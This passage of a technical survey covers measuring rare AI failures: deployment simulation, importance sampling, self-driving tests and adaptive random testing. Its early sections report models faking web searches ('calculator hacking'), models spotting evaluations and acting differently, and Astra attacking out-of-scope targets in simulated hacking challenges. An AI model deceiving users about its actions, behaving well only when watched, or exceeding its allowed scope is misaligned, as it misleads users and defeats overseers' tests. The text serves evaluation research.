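| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

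Across GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the forecasts correlated strongly with the real rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale). When the real rate of a type of banned content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's set of hard prompts.

However, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 failed their main test because they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the new model would misbehave as often as the old one. Many rates had barely changed, which made that assumption hard to improve on. The simulation was closer than that assumption in eight of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

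The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The real rate was 21 times the forecast. Chance cannot explain this gap. At the real rate, the roughly 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2 would have contained about 70 cases, but the forecast corresponds to three or four.

To find the cause of the errors, the researchers had GPT-5.4 redo replies from its own real conversations. Most of the largest errors remained, so they came mainly from differences between the simulation and the live system, not from using older conversations. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A confidence interval calculated from the simulated replies doesn't account for either kind of error.

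The best argument for sampling without a target is that it can find failures nobody is looking for. Calculator hacking was such a failure when it first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated audit on a simulation of that release and found the behaviour, so the method could have warned OpenAI in advance. A search that rewarded violent or hateful replies would not have been steered towards it.

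Noticing a new problem takes more data than ruling out a known one. The researchers assumed that their audit would reveal a new type of misbehaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new types. With 700,000 real conversations, they could rule out new types more common than about 0.003%. If they had looked for a single known type and found no cases, the rule of three would have given an upper limit about one-seventh as high.

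### Tests that look like tests

Realistic inputs also matter because a language model may recognise a test from artificial details in the prompt and behave differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but never in a test that it recognises. Testers will measure a rate of 0.01% if it recognises 99% of the tests, but 0.95% if it recognises only 5%.

Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from real use or from a test. It labelled 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as tests. It correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of traditional tests, including coding problems, mathematics questions and scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming. The model relied largely on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file named "solution.py".

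A model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted, so the researchers also searched its reasoning for signs that it believed it was in an alignment test. These signs appeared in 0.018% of real conversations, 0.007% of simulated ones and 26.8% of the scheming scenarios.

Models' awareness of being evaluated seems to be growing. According to *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk about tests on OpenAI models, it rose from 2% to 20.6% between early and late versions of one model in a single training run. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) write in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* that this awareness has already influenced alignment test results. Apollo Research found it in 41.1% of its samples from Astra at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest, so it concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had measured were not substantial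 evidence about Astra's alignment either way.

The effect can also go in the other direction, because a model that thinks it is in a toy environment may be careless. The UK's AI Security Institute gave Astra simulated hacking challenges in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention internet access, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. It often considered that the setting might be simulated, and the institute could not tell how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacked only when it correctly recognised a simulation, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use.

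Simulations based on real use are harder to make convincing when the model acts as an agent. An agent may open files, run programs and contact other services hundreds of times in one task. Testers cannot safely let an unreleased model do this on live systems, so OpenAI has another language model simulate the responses. Williams and colleagues gave this simulator the original record of the task, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, past tool responses and read-only access to some services. A judge asked to pick the real record from a pair then chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Without these aids, it did so only 11.6% of the time.

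The Astra simulation was less convincing. The judge mistook it for the real record 42.6% of the time, and Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original records. Those records came from several models, so some of the difference may be due to Astra itself. When OpenAI left out every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level-3 flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Comparisons between models may therefore be more reliable than either model's absolute rate.

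### The limits of past use

Distribution-matched sampling assumes that future use will resemble past use. The 2001 review by Chen and colleagues lists the problems this causes for ordinary software: a new product has no record of use, habits change, and different users do different things. Williams and colleagues found that, for a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next, though updates to the models' instructions may explain some of this. They suggest using only the most recent conversations. But recent conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that no earlier model had. The modest 2.5-fold error from older conversations also comes from fairly similar releases.

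Privacy also limits which conversations can be sampled. OpenAI excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from developers' own applications, so its ChatGPT forecasts provide little information about those uses. When Sheahan and Carroll instead used the public WildChat collection, as outsiders would have to, their estimates were typically within about a factor of three of the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11. But the errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. About two-thirds of the sampled chats had at most two user messages.

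Public chats do have the advantage that anyone can give the same ones to models from competing companies. Sheahan and Carroll did this with 10,000 prompts and 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool that stages high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll could not tell whether ordinary chats reveal something about high-stakes behaviour or whether Petri's scores mostly reflect ordinary failures.

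The most serious objection to random sampling is that measuring a rare failure requires sampling and judging a very large number of replies. The precision of an estimate depends mainly on how many failures the tester sees. Measuring a failure rate p to within about 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence, takes roughly 100 failures, or about 100/p draws. For a rate of one in 100,000, that is 10 million replies, each of which must be judged.

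Reichherzer and colleagues faced this problem when they trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, to write safer code for checking passwords and other secrets. The original and retrained models typically made no mistakes in 2,000 attempts each, so the researchers could not tell whether the training had helped. They needed a few hundred thousand attempts in total to show that it had.

Supporters of random sampling reply that each draw takes little time and that, as Böhme and Paul showed, even a very effective search can lose to random testing if it spends too long on each test. This doesn't help when failures are too rare to show up in a sample of practical size. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations, which a simulation of one million would have less than a 10% chance of including. A sample of ordinary use also doesn't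 show what a determined attacker could achieve by choosing the inputs. Even Hamlet and Taylor, who doubted that partition testing could inspire confidence, made an exception for catastrophic failures, which may be so infrequent that users discover them only when it is too late. They thought that only tests designed to seek out such failures could find them first.

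## The case for searching first and correcting afterwards

Searching first and correcting the count afterwards is called *importance sampling*. The altered distribution, in which the search has made failures common, is the *proposal distribution*.

### Weighting the failures

Let x stand for one complete test, including the input, the output and any other chance events. Let r(x) be its probability under the reference distribution and q(x) its probability under the proposal. Let F(x) be 1 if the test fails and 0 if it passes. The failure rate is the total probability of all the failures:

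p = Σ r(x) F(x).

Multiplying and dividing each term by q(x) leaves the sum unchanged:

p = Σ q(x) × [r(x)/q(x)] × F(x).

The failure rate p is the average value of [r(x)/q(x)] × F(x) over tests drawn from the proposal. The ratio r(x)/q(x) is the importance weight, w(x). A tester can therefore estimate p by drawing n tests from the proposal, adding up the weights of those that fail and dividing by n. This estimate is unbiased, which means that over many repetitions of the experiment it would average p.

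The one condition is that the proposal must give some probability to every failure that can happen under the reference distribution, so q(x) must be above zero wherever r(x)F(x) is.

The faulty two-number program fails on 3.5% of inputs when both numbers range from 0 to 10, and on 14% when both stay below 5. If a tester draws only numbers below 5, each pair is four times as likely to come up as under random sampling from the full range. Every weight is therefore 1/4, and a quarter of 14% is the correct 3.5%. The tester needs less than a quarter as many draws as random sampling for the same precision. This works because every failing pair has both numbers below 5. If the tester instead keeps x below 2 and lets y range up to 10, 10% of the tests fail and every weight is 1/5, so the estimate settles at 2%. These draws never include the failures with x above 2, so taking more of them won't correct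 the estimate.

The ideal proposal would produce only failures, in the same proportions as in real use:

q*(x) = r(x) F(x) / p.

Every weight would then equal p, so a single draw would give the exact answer. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, call this the zero-variance distribution. For the two-number program, the tester would draw evenly from the strip of failing inputs. But calculating the weights would require knowing the strip's area, which the experiment is supposed to measure. Yang and colleagues describe the same circularity in language models. The best guide for steering a reply would be the probability, after each word, that the reply will end in failure. Before the first word, that probability is the failure rate the tester is trying to estimate.

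An imperfect proposal can still greatly reduce the number of draws needed. Suppose the chatbot that fails once in 100,000 requests has two failure regions, A with a probability of one in a million and B with a probability of nine in a million. A tester finds a proposal that raises each probability to 25%. Each failure in A then has a weight of 0.000004, and each failure in B has a weight of 0.000036. With 1,000 draws, the tester can estimate the overall failure rate with a standard error of about 5% of the true rate. Random sampling would need about 44 million draws for the same precision.

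### Searches that keep track of probabilities

Many searches provide no usable weights. A deterministic search that starts from a fixed prompt, always makes the change with the highest score, and reports the best prompt it finds will report the same prompt every time. Treated as a proposal distribution, it gives that prompt a probability of 1 and every other failure a probability of 0. The corrected estimate is then the probability that a user sends that exact prompt, which leaves out all the other failures.

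Adaptive stress testing takes probability into account but has the same limitation, because it looks for the most probable path to a failure instead of estimating the combined probability of all such paths. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer note in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) that searches for individual failures tend to converge on a single one, such as the most likely or most severe.

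Adding randomness to a search isn't always enough to allow a correction afterwards. An attacker model might write 50 prompts, discard 49 and rewrite the remaining one ten times. To calculate the probability that this process would produce the final prompt, the tester would have to add up the probabilities of every sequence of drafts and choices that could have led to it.

A search can provide weights if it draws its tests from distributions whose probabilities it can calculate, and if the tester counts every draw, including the passes. Delecki and colleagues do this for systems that make a series of decisions, such as aircraft controllers. At each step t, their program draws a disturbance x_t, such as an error in a sensor reading, from a proposal that depends on the current state, s_t. If d is the distribution of disturbances expected in operation, the weight of a whole run is the product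 of the weights of its steps:

w = Π d(x_t | s_t) / q(x_t | s_t).

Everything else in the run, including the system's own decisions, has the same probability under both distributions once the disturbances and states are fixed. It therefore cancels out of the run's weight, so the tester doesn't need to know how the system works. The program improves its proposal as it goes, and it calculates each run's weight from the version of the proposal that produced that run.

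### How many draws a proposal needs

An unbiased estimate can still be far from the truth in any one experiment. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that the number of draws needed depends on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D, which measures how far the proposal q is from the ideal proposal q*. D is the average of the logarithm of q*(x)/q(x) over failures, weighted by how often each failure happens in real use. About e^D draws are necessary and sufficient for an accurate estimate, provided the logarithm doesn't vary too much between failures.

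For the ideal proposal, D is zero and one draw is enough. For random sampling, q*(x)/q(x) is 1/p for every failure, so e^D is also 1/p, the average number of draws needed to find one failure. The required number of draws grows exponentially with D, and small mismatches add up over a long test. Suppose a proposal gives each step of a typical failure 10% less probability than the ideal proposal would. A 20-step test then needs about eight draws, a 100-step test about 38,000, and a 200-step test about 1.4 billion, which can be more than random sampling would need.

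Testers often judge a proposal by the variance of its estimates, but a few very large weights can dominate the variance. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) gives a case where the variance is infinite but D is finite. A tester relying on the variance in that case would wrongly conclude that no number of draws is enough.

With a well-chosen proposal, rarity may hardly matter. Beh and colleagues studied the chance that a normally distributed quantity exceeds a very high threshold. With the best bell-shaped proposal, e^D levels off at about 1.5, however rare the event becomes. But this assumes that the tester knows where to centre the proposal and how wide to make it. With several variables, D grows without limit as the event becomes rarer if the proposal's direction stays even slightly off. Beh and colleagues also suspect that once a tester can make enough random draws to see many failures,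 random sampling may converge faster than importance sampling.

### Missing nine-tenths of the failures

Now suppose that the search for failures in the chatbot discovers only region A. The resulting proposal raises A's probability from one in a million to 50% but leaves B's at nine in a million. In 1,000 draws, the tester sees about 500 failures in A, each with a weight of 0.000002. The estimate comes to

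500 × 0.000002 / 1,000 = 0.000001,

or one in a million, a tenth of the true rate. Its apparent standard error is only about 3%, because the number of A failures varies little from one experiment to the next.

This is *under-coverage*, where the proposal rarely samples failures that the reference distribution produces. The estimate is still unbiased because the proposal can sample B, but 1,000 draws have only a 0.9% chance of including a failure in B. When one appears, it has a weight of 1 and raises the estimate to about one in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. These rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates, so the average over many experiments is exactly right. But a tester who runs one experiment will almost certainly get an estimate ten times too low.

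The divergence formula gives about 27,000 draws for this proposal, which is too few because q*(x)/q(x) varies so widely, from 0.2 in A to 100,000 in B. Beh and colleagues derived an exact condition that covers such cases. The number of draws must be much larger than q*(x)/q(x) for nearly all the failures that happen in real use. Nine-tenths of the chatbot's failures are in B, so the tester needs far more than 100,000 draws, just as with random sampling, and the 500 failures in A don't reduce that number.

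Testers often check their weights by calculating the *effective sample size*,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which estimates how many equally weighted draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. If one draw in 1,000 has as much weight as the other 999 put together, and those are all equal, the effective sample size is only about four. This is a useful warning, but it wouldn't help here. About half of the draws are failures with tiny weights and the rest are harmless replies with weights of about 2, so the effective sample size is a respectable 500. The calculation uses only the weights that the tester has seen, and none of them come from B. The tester could also check that the weights average 1, as they should in the long run, but the missing region is too small to make a visible difference.

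The measured variance is no more reliable as a check on whether there have been enough draws. Chatterjee and Diaconis proved that, for any chosen tolerance, this check will probably pass within a fixed number of draws, whatever the problem. Some problems need far more draws than others, so the check must sometimes pass too early. They suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they give an example in which this also fails because the most important outcome has not yet been drawn.

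A guided search can easily produce this kind of proposal because optimisation can concentrate it on a few failures that are easy to find, as Yang and colleagues warn.

One precaution is to take some of the draws from the reference distribution. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, showed that this limits the weights. If 10% of the draws come from the reference distribution, no weight can exceed 10, and the tester needs at most about ten times as many draws as with random sampling. But this only limits the harm from a bad proposal. In the chatbot example, the largest weight is already only about 2, and 1,000 draws still miss B.

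### Crash rates on simulated roads

The best-known success of importance sampling in AI testing comes from self-driving cars. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, simulated a self-driving car in traffic modelled on large datasets of real driving. They trained a neural network to set when a nearby vehicle should make a dangerous move, such as cutting in front of the car, and with what probability. All the other vehicles drove normally, and so did the chosen vehicle most of the time.

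The car crashed about once in every 6.3 million 400-metre tests in ordinary simulated traffic, and about once in every 310 in the altered traffic. After weighting, the estimated rate for each type of crash agreed with the rate from ordinary traffic, within the precision of the experiment. The table shows how many tests each method needed to estimate the crash rate to within about 30%.

| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Altered traffic | Reduction |
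|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| Urban roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |

These figures exclude the simulations used to train the network. The method probably works on long journeys because it changes the vehicles' behaviour so little. Each step in which a vehicle follows its normal behaviour contributes a factor of 1 to the weight, so a journey of thousands of steps may have only a few factors that differ from 1.

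Feng and colleagues also drove a real car on two test tracks, where it reacted to virtual traffic. They reached the same precision after 156 tests on one track and 117 on the other, compared with more than 20 million for ordinary traffic. They had simplified the models of how other vehicles drive to make the experiment manageable, which makes this roughly 100,000-fold reduction less impressive.

Their first training method shows how a search can hide failures. To make the estimate less variable, the researchers gave the network a score of zero for a test without a crash and a penalty for a crash, with larger penalties for crashes with larger weights. But when the network learned from traffic it controlled, it could also improve its score by avoiding the crashes with the largest weights. The raw crash rate rose during training, yet the final estimate was too low. The researchers solved this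 by collecting the training data with a fixed policy, which chose the dangerous move 1% of the time and otherwise followed normal driving.

Even a perfectly weighted estimate is only as realistic as the traffic model. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) points out that a simulation can reproduce ordinary driving well and still get the frequency of dangerous events wrong, because real driving data contain so few of them. Feng and colleagues varied the traffic and the road layout, but not the weather.

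### Systems with several ways to fail

Delecki and colleagues tested their method on four simulated systems: a controller balancing a pendulum, a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, a system for avoiding mid-air collisions, and one that stops an F-16 fighter from hitting the ground. They gave each method 50,000 simulations, repeated the experiment ten times, and compared the results with reference rates from ten million random simulations.

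One rival, the *cross-entropy method*, repeatedly adjusts a simple proposal to resemble the failures found so far. The version tested used the same proposal at every step, whatever the state of the system. The table shows the average size of each method's error, as a percentage of the reference rate.

| System | Failures per million runs | Random sampling | Cross-entropy method | Delecki and colleagues |
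|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 19.6 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Pedestrian crossing | 59.0 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Mid-air collision | 22.3 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 ground collision | 65.9 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Random sampling did badly because 50,000 runs contain only about one to three failures on average. The 6% error for the pendulum is about as small as the experiment could detect, because the reference rate was estimated from only about 200 failures, which makes it uncertain by about 7%.

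The cross-entropy method's pendulum result is a real case of under-coverage. The pendulum can fall left or right, but the search learned to push it in only one direction. Its estimates were about 54% too low on average and varied little between repetitions, so repeating the experiment would not have exposed the mistake. Another rival method, which used reinforcement learning to build its proposal, underestimated the failure rate by an average of 91% in both aircraft problems. That is close to the tenfold error in the chatbot example.

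Delecki and colleagues' proposal could push the pendulum in different directions depending on which way it was leaning, and it found both ways for the pendulum to fall. They also trained the proposal to minimise the divergence D, which heavily penalises giving too little probability to any common type of failure. They could not calculate D exactly without knowing all the failures, so they approximated it with samples that included near misses.

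### An upper limit instead of an estimate

Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, proved that under-coverage can go unnoticed even in a simple problem. Suppose a system fails when a standard normal variable is above 5 or below −4.5. The lower tail is about 12 times as likely as the upper one. If the tester centres the proposal distribution on 5, the chance that a draw falls below −4.5 is about one in 10^21. The estimate will converge on the probability of the upper tail alone, which is about one-thirteenth of the true failure rate, and the measured error will look acceptable.

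They also tested two popular search methods on a problem with two variables and two main ways to fail. A cross-entropy search with a single bell-shaped proposal found only one of the two ways to fail. Its estimates were about 50% too low, although its apparent relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive multilevel splitting, which repeatedly copies the simulations that come closest to failure, gave estimates 30–40% too low. The cross-entropy search performed well with two bell-shaped components, but a tester would not normally know in advance how many were needed.

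As a safeguard, they estimate an upper limit on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. This assumes that if a combination of disturbances makes the system fail, making any of them more extreme will not make it safe. A passed test therefore shows that all milder combinations are safe too. The method collects tests from any search, marks off everything that the passed tests have shown to be safe, and treats the rest as possible failures. A neural network then draws a smoother boundary around this region without excluding any of the possible failures.

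Next, the method looks for the most probable point in each part of the enlarged region and builds a proposal with one component centred on each. It then uses importance sampling to estimate the region's total probability. Since the region contains every real failure, this probability is an upper limit on the true failure rate, although the estimate still has some sampling error. A poor neural network makes the limit looser but not invalid. In the two-variable problem, Arief and colleagues started from the samples of the flawed cross-entropy search and still obtained a valid upper limit.

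They also applied the method to a simulated self-driving car following a human driver, whose acceleration changed at random every four seconds, for 60 seconds. None of 10,000 random simulations ended in a crash. The researchers report that they could check whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million with about 1,000 simulations using their method. This took 400 seconds and, by their account, would have taken 3.7 months with random simulation. Nobody knew the true crash rate, so they could not check the limit directly. However, the single-component cross-entropy search and the splitting method both gave lower estimates than more flexible methods, which suggests that they missed some crashes.

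The guarantee depends on an assumption that the researchers say the driving problem only comes close to satisfying. The assumption is at least plausible for driving, because harder braking by the driver ahead usually makes a crash more likely. But prompts have no obvious scale from mild to extreme, so a chatbot's harmless reply to one prompt doesn't show that any other prompt is safe.

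## Whether failures cluster: adaptive random testing

In *adaptive random testing*, the tester draws inputs at random but runs only those far from inputs that have already passed. The method uses no scores, gradients or training records to choose inputs, so it can beat random sampling only if inputs close to a passed test are less likely than average to fail, which is true when failures cluster.

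Suppose a program has 100 possible inputs, arranged in a row, and ten of them cause failures. Random sampling with replacement takes ten tests on average to find a failure. If the ten failing inputs are side by side, a tester can try every tenth input, in random order. One of these must fail, and the tester will reach it in 5.5 tests on average. If the failing inputs are scattered at random, spacing out the tests doesn't help. The average is then 9.2 tests, which is below ten only because the tester never repeats an input.

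### Blocks, strips and points

Software engineers distinguish three *failure patterns*, which describe how failing inputs are spread among all possible inputs. In a *block pattern*, they fill one or a few compact areas. In a *strip pattern*, they form a long, narrow band, like the one across the corner of the two-number program's map. In a *point pattern*, they are single inputs or tiny areas scattered over the whole map, as in a program that fails only when x is a multiple of 97.

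Early studies mostly found that failures cluster, according to a 2010 review by Chen and colleagues. White and Cohen (1980) showed that when a programmer gets a condition wrong, the inputs between the correct boundary and the wrong one take the wrong path through the program, so they often fail together. Ammann and Knight (1988) found continuous failure regions in a small sample of programs. Bishop (1993) studied control functions for nuclear reactors and found that almost every fault produced a single connected region. Chan and colleagues (1996), who named the three patterns, argued that blocks and strips are much more common than points. But all this evidence comes from programs that work on numbers, where it is obvious which inputs are neighbours.

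### Choosing the farthest candidate

The original version of adaptive random testing is the *fixed-size-candidate-set* algorithm, which Chen and colleagues described in their 2004 paper. It works as follows:

1. The tester runs one randomly drawn input.
2. If the test passes, the algorithm draws k new inputs at random as candidates.
3. For each candidate, it measures the distance to every input already run and keeps the shortest.
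4. The tester runs the candidate whose shortest distance is the greatest, and discards the others.
5. The tester repeats steps 2 to 4 until a test fails or the budget runs out.

The distance between two pairs of numbers, (a, b) and (c, d), is the straight-line distance, √((a − c)² + (b − d)²).

Suppose someone testing the two-number program has already run (3, 2), (8, 3) and (6, 8), all of which passed. With k = 3, the algorithm draws three candidates:

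| Candidate | Distance to (3, 2) | Distance to (8, 3) | Distance to (6, 8) | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 1.00 | 5.00 | 5.83 | 1.00 |
| (7, 5) | 5.00 | 2.24 | 3.16 | 2.24 |
| (0.5, 3) | 2.69 | 7.50 | 7.43 | 2.69 |

The tester runs (0.5, 3), because even its nearest neighbour is 2.69 away. Its coordinates add up to 3.5, which puts it in the failing strip, so the test exposes the bug. This was partly luck, because the algorithm had no information about where the strip was and would have picked the same test if the strip had crossed the opposite corner.

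Chen and colleagues tested the algorithm on 12 published numerical programs after planting errors in them. The programs failed on between 0.03% and 0.18% of inputs. Raising the number of candidates, k, from 2 to 10 reduced the number of tests needed, but going beyond 10 made little difference, so they used 10. On nine of the programs, the expected number of tests up to the first failure (the F-measure) was 34–52% lower than with random sampling. For tanh, it fell from 558 to 307. It fell by 11% on a tenth program and by less than 2% on the other two, which was within the margin of error.

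### The most that spreading can gain

Researchers have since invented many other ways to spread tests out. Some rule out new tests within a certain distance of old ones, and others divide up the inputs and test the emptiest part. The best of these methods also cut the F-measure by about half, and there is a theoretical reason they do no better.

Chen and Merkel (2008), in *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, derived the limit by imagining a tester who knows more than any real one. This tester knows the size, shape and orientation of a single connected failure region but not its location, and so treats every location as equally likely. Even so, the tester's F-measure is at least half that of random sampling with replacement at the same failure rate. In their 2010 review, Chen and colleagues add that the limit also holds for several connected regions. Merkel (2005), in the doctoral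 thesis *Analysis and enhancements of adaptive random testing*, had already put the greatest possible improvement at 50%.

The best strategy is to test a regular grid of inputs, spaced so that the failure region cannot fit between them. *A Revisit of Three Studies Related to Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) compares this to fishing with a net when all the fish in the ocean have the same known size and shape. The grid is certain to hit the region, but only if it covers the whole input space.

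A simplified argument, which ignores what happens at the edges of the map, gives the same limit. If the region covers a share p of the inputs and could be anywhere, each test rules out at most a share p of its possible locations. After k passed tests, the chance that the region is still undiscovered is therefore at least 1 − kp, however cleverly the tester placed them. The F-measure is the sum of these chances for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, so

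F ≥ 1 + (1 − p) + (1 − 2p) + … + 0 = (1/p + 1)/2.

For the ten failing boxes, p is 0.1 and the limit is 5.5 tests. When p is small, the limit is about half of 1/p.

By the same reasoning, the chance of finding at least one failure in n tests (the P-measure) is at most np, so spreading tests out gains almost nothing when failures are rare. For the chatbot that fails once in 100,000 requests, spreading 2,000 tests perfectly could raise this chance only from 1.98% to 2.00%. Spreading helps by avoiding overlap between tests, but 2,000 random tests would almost never trigger such a rare failure more than once anyway.

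The limit is an average over all possible failure locations, so a method can beat it on a particular program. One of the 12 programs in the 2004 experiment, el2, showed a 52% reduction. This is consistent with the theorem, because el2's failures are in one fixed place, which may happen to suit the algorithm.

The number of tests falls much further if each test gives some clue to the location. Suppose each time a tester opens a box without finding a failure, they learn whether the failing block is to the left or to the right. They can then start in the middle and halve the search area each time, so they need at most four tests. If the block covers only a thousandth of a much longer row, they need at most ten tests, compared with about 500 for a grid and 1,000 for random sampling. The advantage over random sampling keeps growing as failures become rarer, whereas spreading the tests out can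 at best halve the number needed.

Real clues are rarely so clear, but the 3,100-fold reduction that Uesato and colleagues achieved with the simulated humanoid shows how much they can help. The limit does not apply to their predictor, or to a search that uses a miss distance or a judge's score, because all of these give information about where failures are. For ordinary software, Chen, Kuo and colleagues likewise recommend looking for even partial information about where failures are likely, instead of trying to spread tests more evenly.

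### Gains and losses in practice

*A Survey on Adaptive Random Testing* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 140 papers published between 2001 and 2017. The table shows the survey's range of results for several types of program. A positive figure means adaptive random testing did better than random sampling.

| Type of program | Worst result | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | −2% | 93% |
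| Object-oriented | 0% | 123% |
| Web applications | −2% | 16% |
| Text inputs | −48% | 462% |
| Configurable systems | −2,365% | 88% |

These figures mix several measures, so they aren't directly comparable. An improvement can exceed 100% only on a measure where higher is better, such as the number of faults found, while a loss can reach 2,365% only where lower is better. If that loss was in the number of tests, the method needed almost 25 times as many as random sampling. It occurred on a small program called schedule2, where the best result was an 80% improvement.

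The results for numerical programs also vary more than the early experiments suggest. Walkinshaw and Fraser tested eight components of two widely used software libraries and found almost no benefit on seven, where the gains and losses were all below 2.3%, and a 9% gain on the eighth. Choosing the tests also takes time, which led Arcuri and Briand (2011) to conclude in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness?* that the method is of little use in most situations.

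According to the survey, adaptive random testing does best when failures are rare and lie in a few compact regions, or when one region is much larger than the others. It is less effective when inputs have many dimensions, meaning that each input contains many separate numbers. This may be partly because the algorithm tends to crowd its early tests towards the edges of the input space, where a candidate has neighbours on fewer sides. A compact failure region is more likely to cover the middle than a corner, so some of those tests are wasted. More dimensions create more edges, and some versions of the method then spread their tests less evenly than random sampling does.

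Researchers have rarely tested the method on inputs with many dimensions, which is the condition that matters for language models. Of the 73 papers that simulated numerical inputs, 96% used two dimensions, at most four papers used any given number above four, and none used more than 15. A language model's prompt may contain thousands of words, and the numerical representations that researchers use to compare texts typically have hundreds of dimensions.

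The simulated failures were also fairly common. In more than half of the 70 papers that simulated failures, the lowest failure rate was one in 1,000 or one in 2,000. Only one paper used a rate as low as one in 100,000, the chatbot's rate in the earlier examples. Low failure rates should favour adaptive random testing, so its results might have looked better with rarer failures. But most of the simulations also assumed that failures form connected regions, as the method needs, so they could not show whether real failures do. In experiments on real programs, more than 55 papers used artificial faults and only 12 used real ones.

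### What counts as a neighbour

A tester who uses adaptive random testing on anything other than numbers must decide how to measure the distance between two inputs. The algorithm will run with any measure, but one that gives every pair of inputs a distance of zero makes it a slower form of random sampling. In their 2010 review, Chen and colleagues say that the distance should predict whether two inputs will fail in the same way. Map distance does this for many numerical programs, because similar numbers usually lead to similar calculations.

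For other programs, they suggest listing the features that affect the program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. Their example is a system that recognises objects by shape, by basic colour and by whether they are larger than one cubic metre. The distance between a small light-red sphere and a small deep-red sphere is zero, because the system treats the two shades alike. A large blue cube is at distance three from both. This method works if the tester knows which features matter, but someone testing a language model is often still trying to find that out.

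In *Adaptive Testing for LLM-Based Applications*, Yoon, Feldt and Yoo (2025) tried several ways of measuring the distance between texts. They tested 46 *prompt templates*, which are fixed instructions with gaps for the user's text, on GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The tasks included logic puzzles, arithmetic and classifying reviews. Each came with a pool of up to 1,000 inputs and their correct answers, so a failure here was a wrong answer. The method ordered the inputs by repeatedly picking the candidate farthest from those already chosen.

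They scored each order from 0 to 100 by how early the failures appeared. A random order scores about 50 on average. Unlike the F-measure, this score reflects every failure in the pool, not just the first.

The most successful distance measure used file compression. If two texts have much in common, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. If C(x) is the compressed size of text x, and xy is the two texts joined together, the *normalised compression distance* is

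(C(xy) − min(C(x), C(y))) / max(C(x), C(y)).

It is near 0 for almost identical texts and near 1 for texts with nothing in common. Another measure used Sentence-BERT, a language model that turns each text into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings, even if they use different words.

The compression distance raised the score by 7.24% on average, or about 3.6 points. Yoon and colleagues give the largest gain on a single task as 34.3%, but it was 34.3 points, from 48.3 to 82.6, which is an increase of 71%. The overall improvement was statistically significant, but the compression distance did worse than random order on 17 of the 46 tasks. Sentence-BERT brought no significant improvement overall.

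| Task | Compression distance | Sentence-BERT | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following directions | 82.6 | 48.7 | 48.3 |
| Counting objects | 60.3 | 26.1 | 50.6 |
| Logical deduction, three objects | 35.6 | 45.5 | 49.9 |
| Logical deduction, seven objects | 55.4 | 49.7 | 49.4 |
| Questions about a table of penguins | 46.3 | 54.9 | 50.5 |
| Classifying encyclopedia entries | 51.9 | 66.6 | 50.1 |

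The choice of distance measure can therefore turn a gain into a loss. On the counting task, the compression distance scored about 10 points above random order, and Sentence-BERT scored about 24 points below it. A third approach, which used compression to select a varied set of inputs as a whole, scored 80.8. Yoon and colleagues suggest that some tasks depend on the form of the text and others on its meaning. The results are still hard to predict, because the compression distance did worse than random order on one deduction task and better on the other, even though both use the same kind of puzzle with different numbers of objects.

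If the failures were scattered, with no connection to distance, any order would score about 50, apart from chance variation. A score of 26.1 suggests that the failing inputs were typical by Sentence-BERT's measure, so the method left them until last. The reverse order would have scored about 74. However, if only a few inputs in a pool fail, chance can also move the score far from 50, so the result for any single task is weak evidence.

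Yoon and colleagues also tried measuring distance only from inputs that had passed, so the method no longer avoided the area around known failures. This should help if failures cluster. With the compression distance, scores rose on 32 of the 46 tasks, but by less than 1% on average. This suggests that failures cluster only weakly by this measure, although the change did not steer the method towards known failures.

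### Clusters in language models' failures

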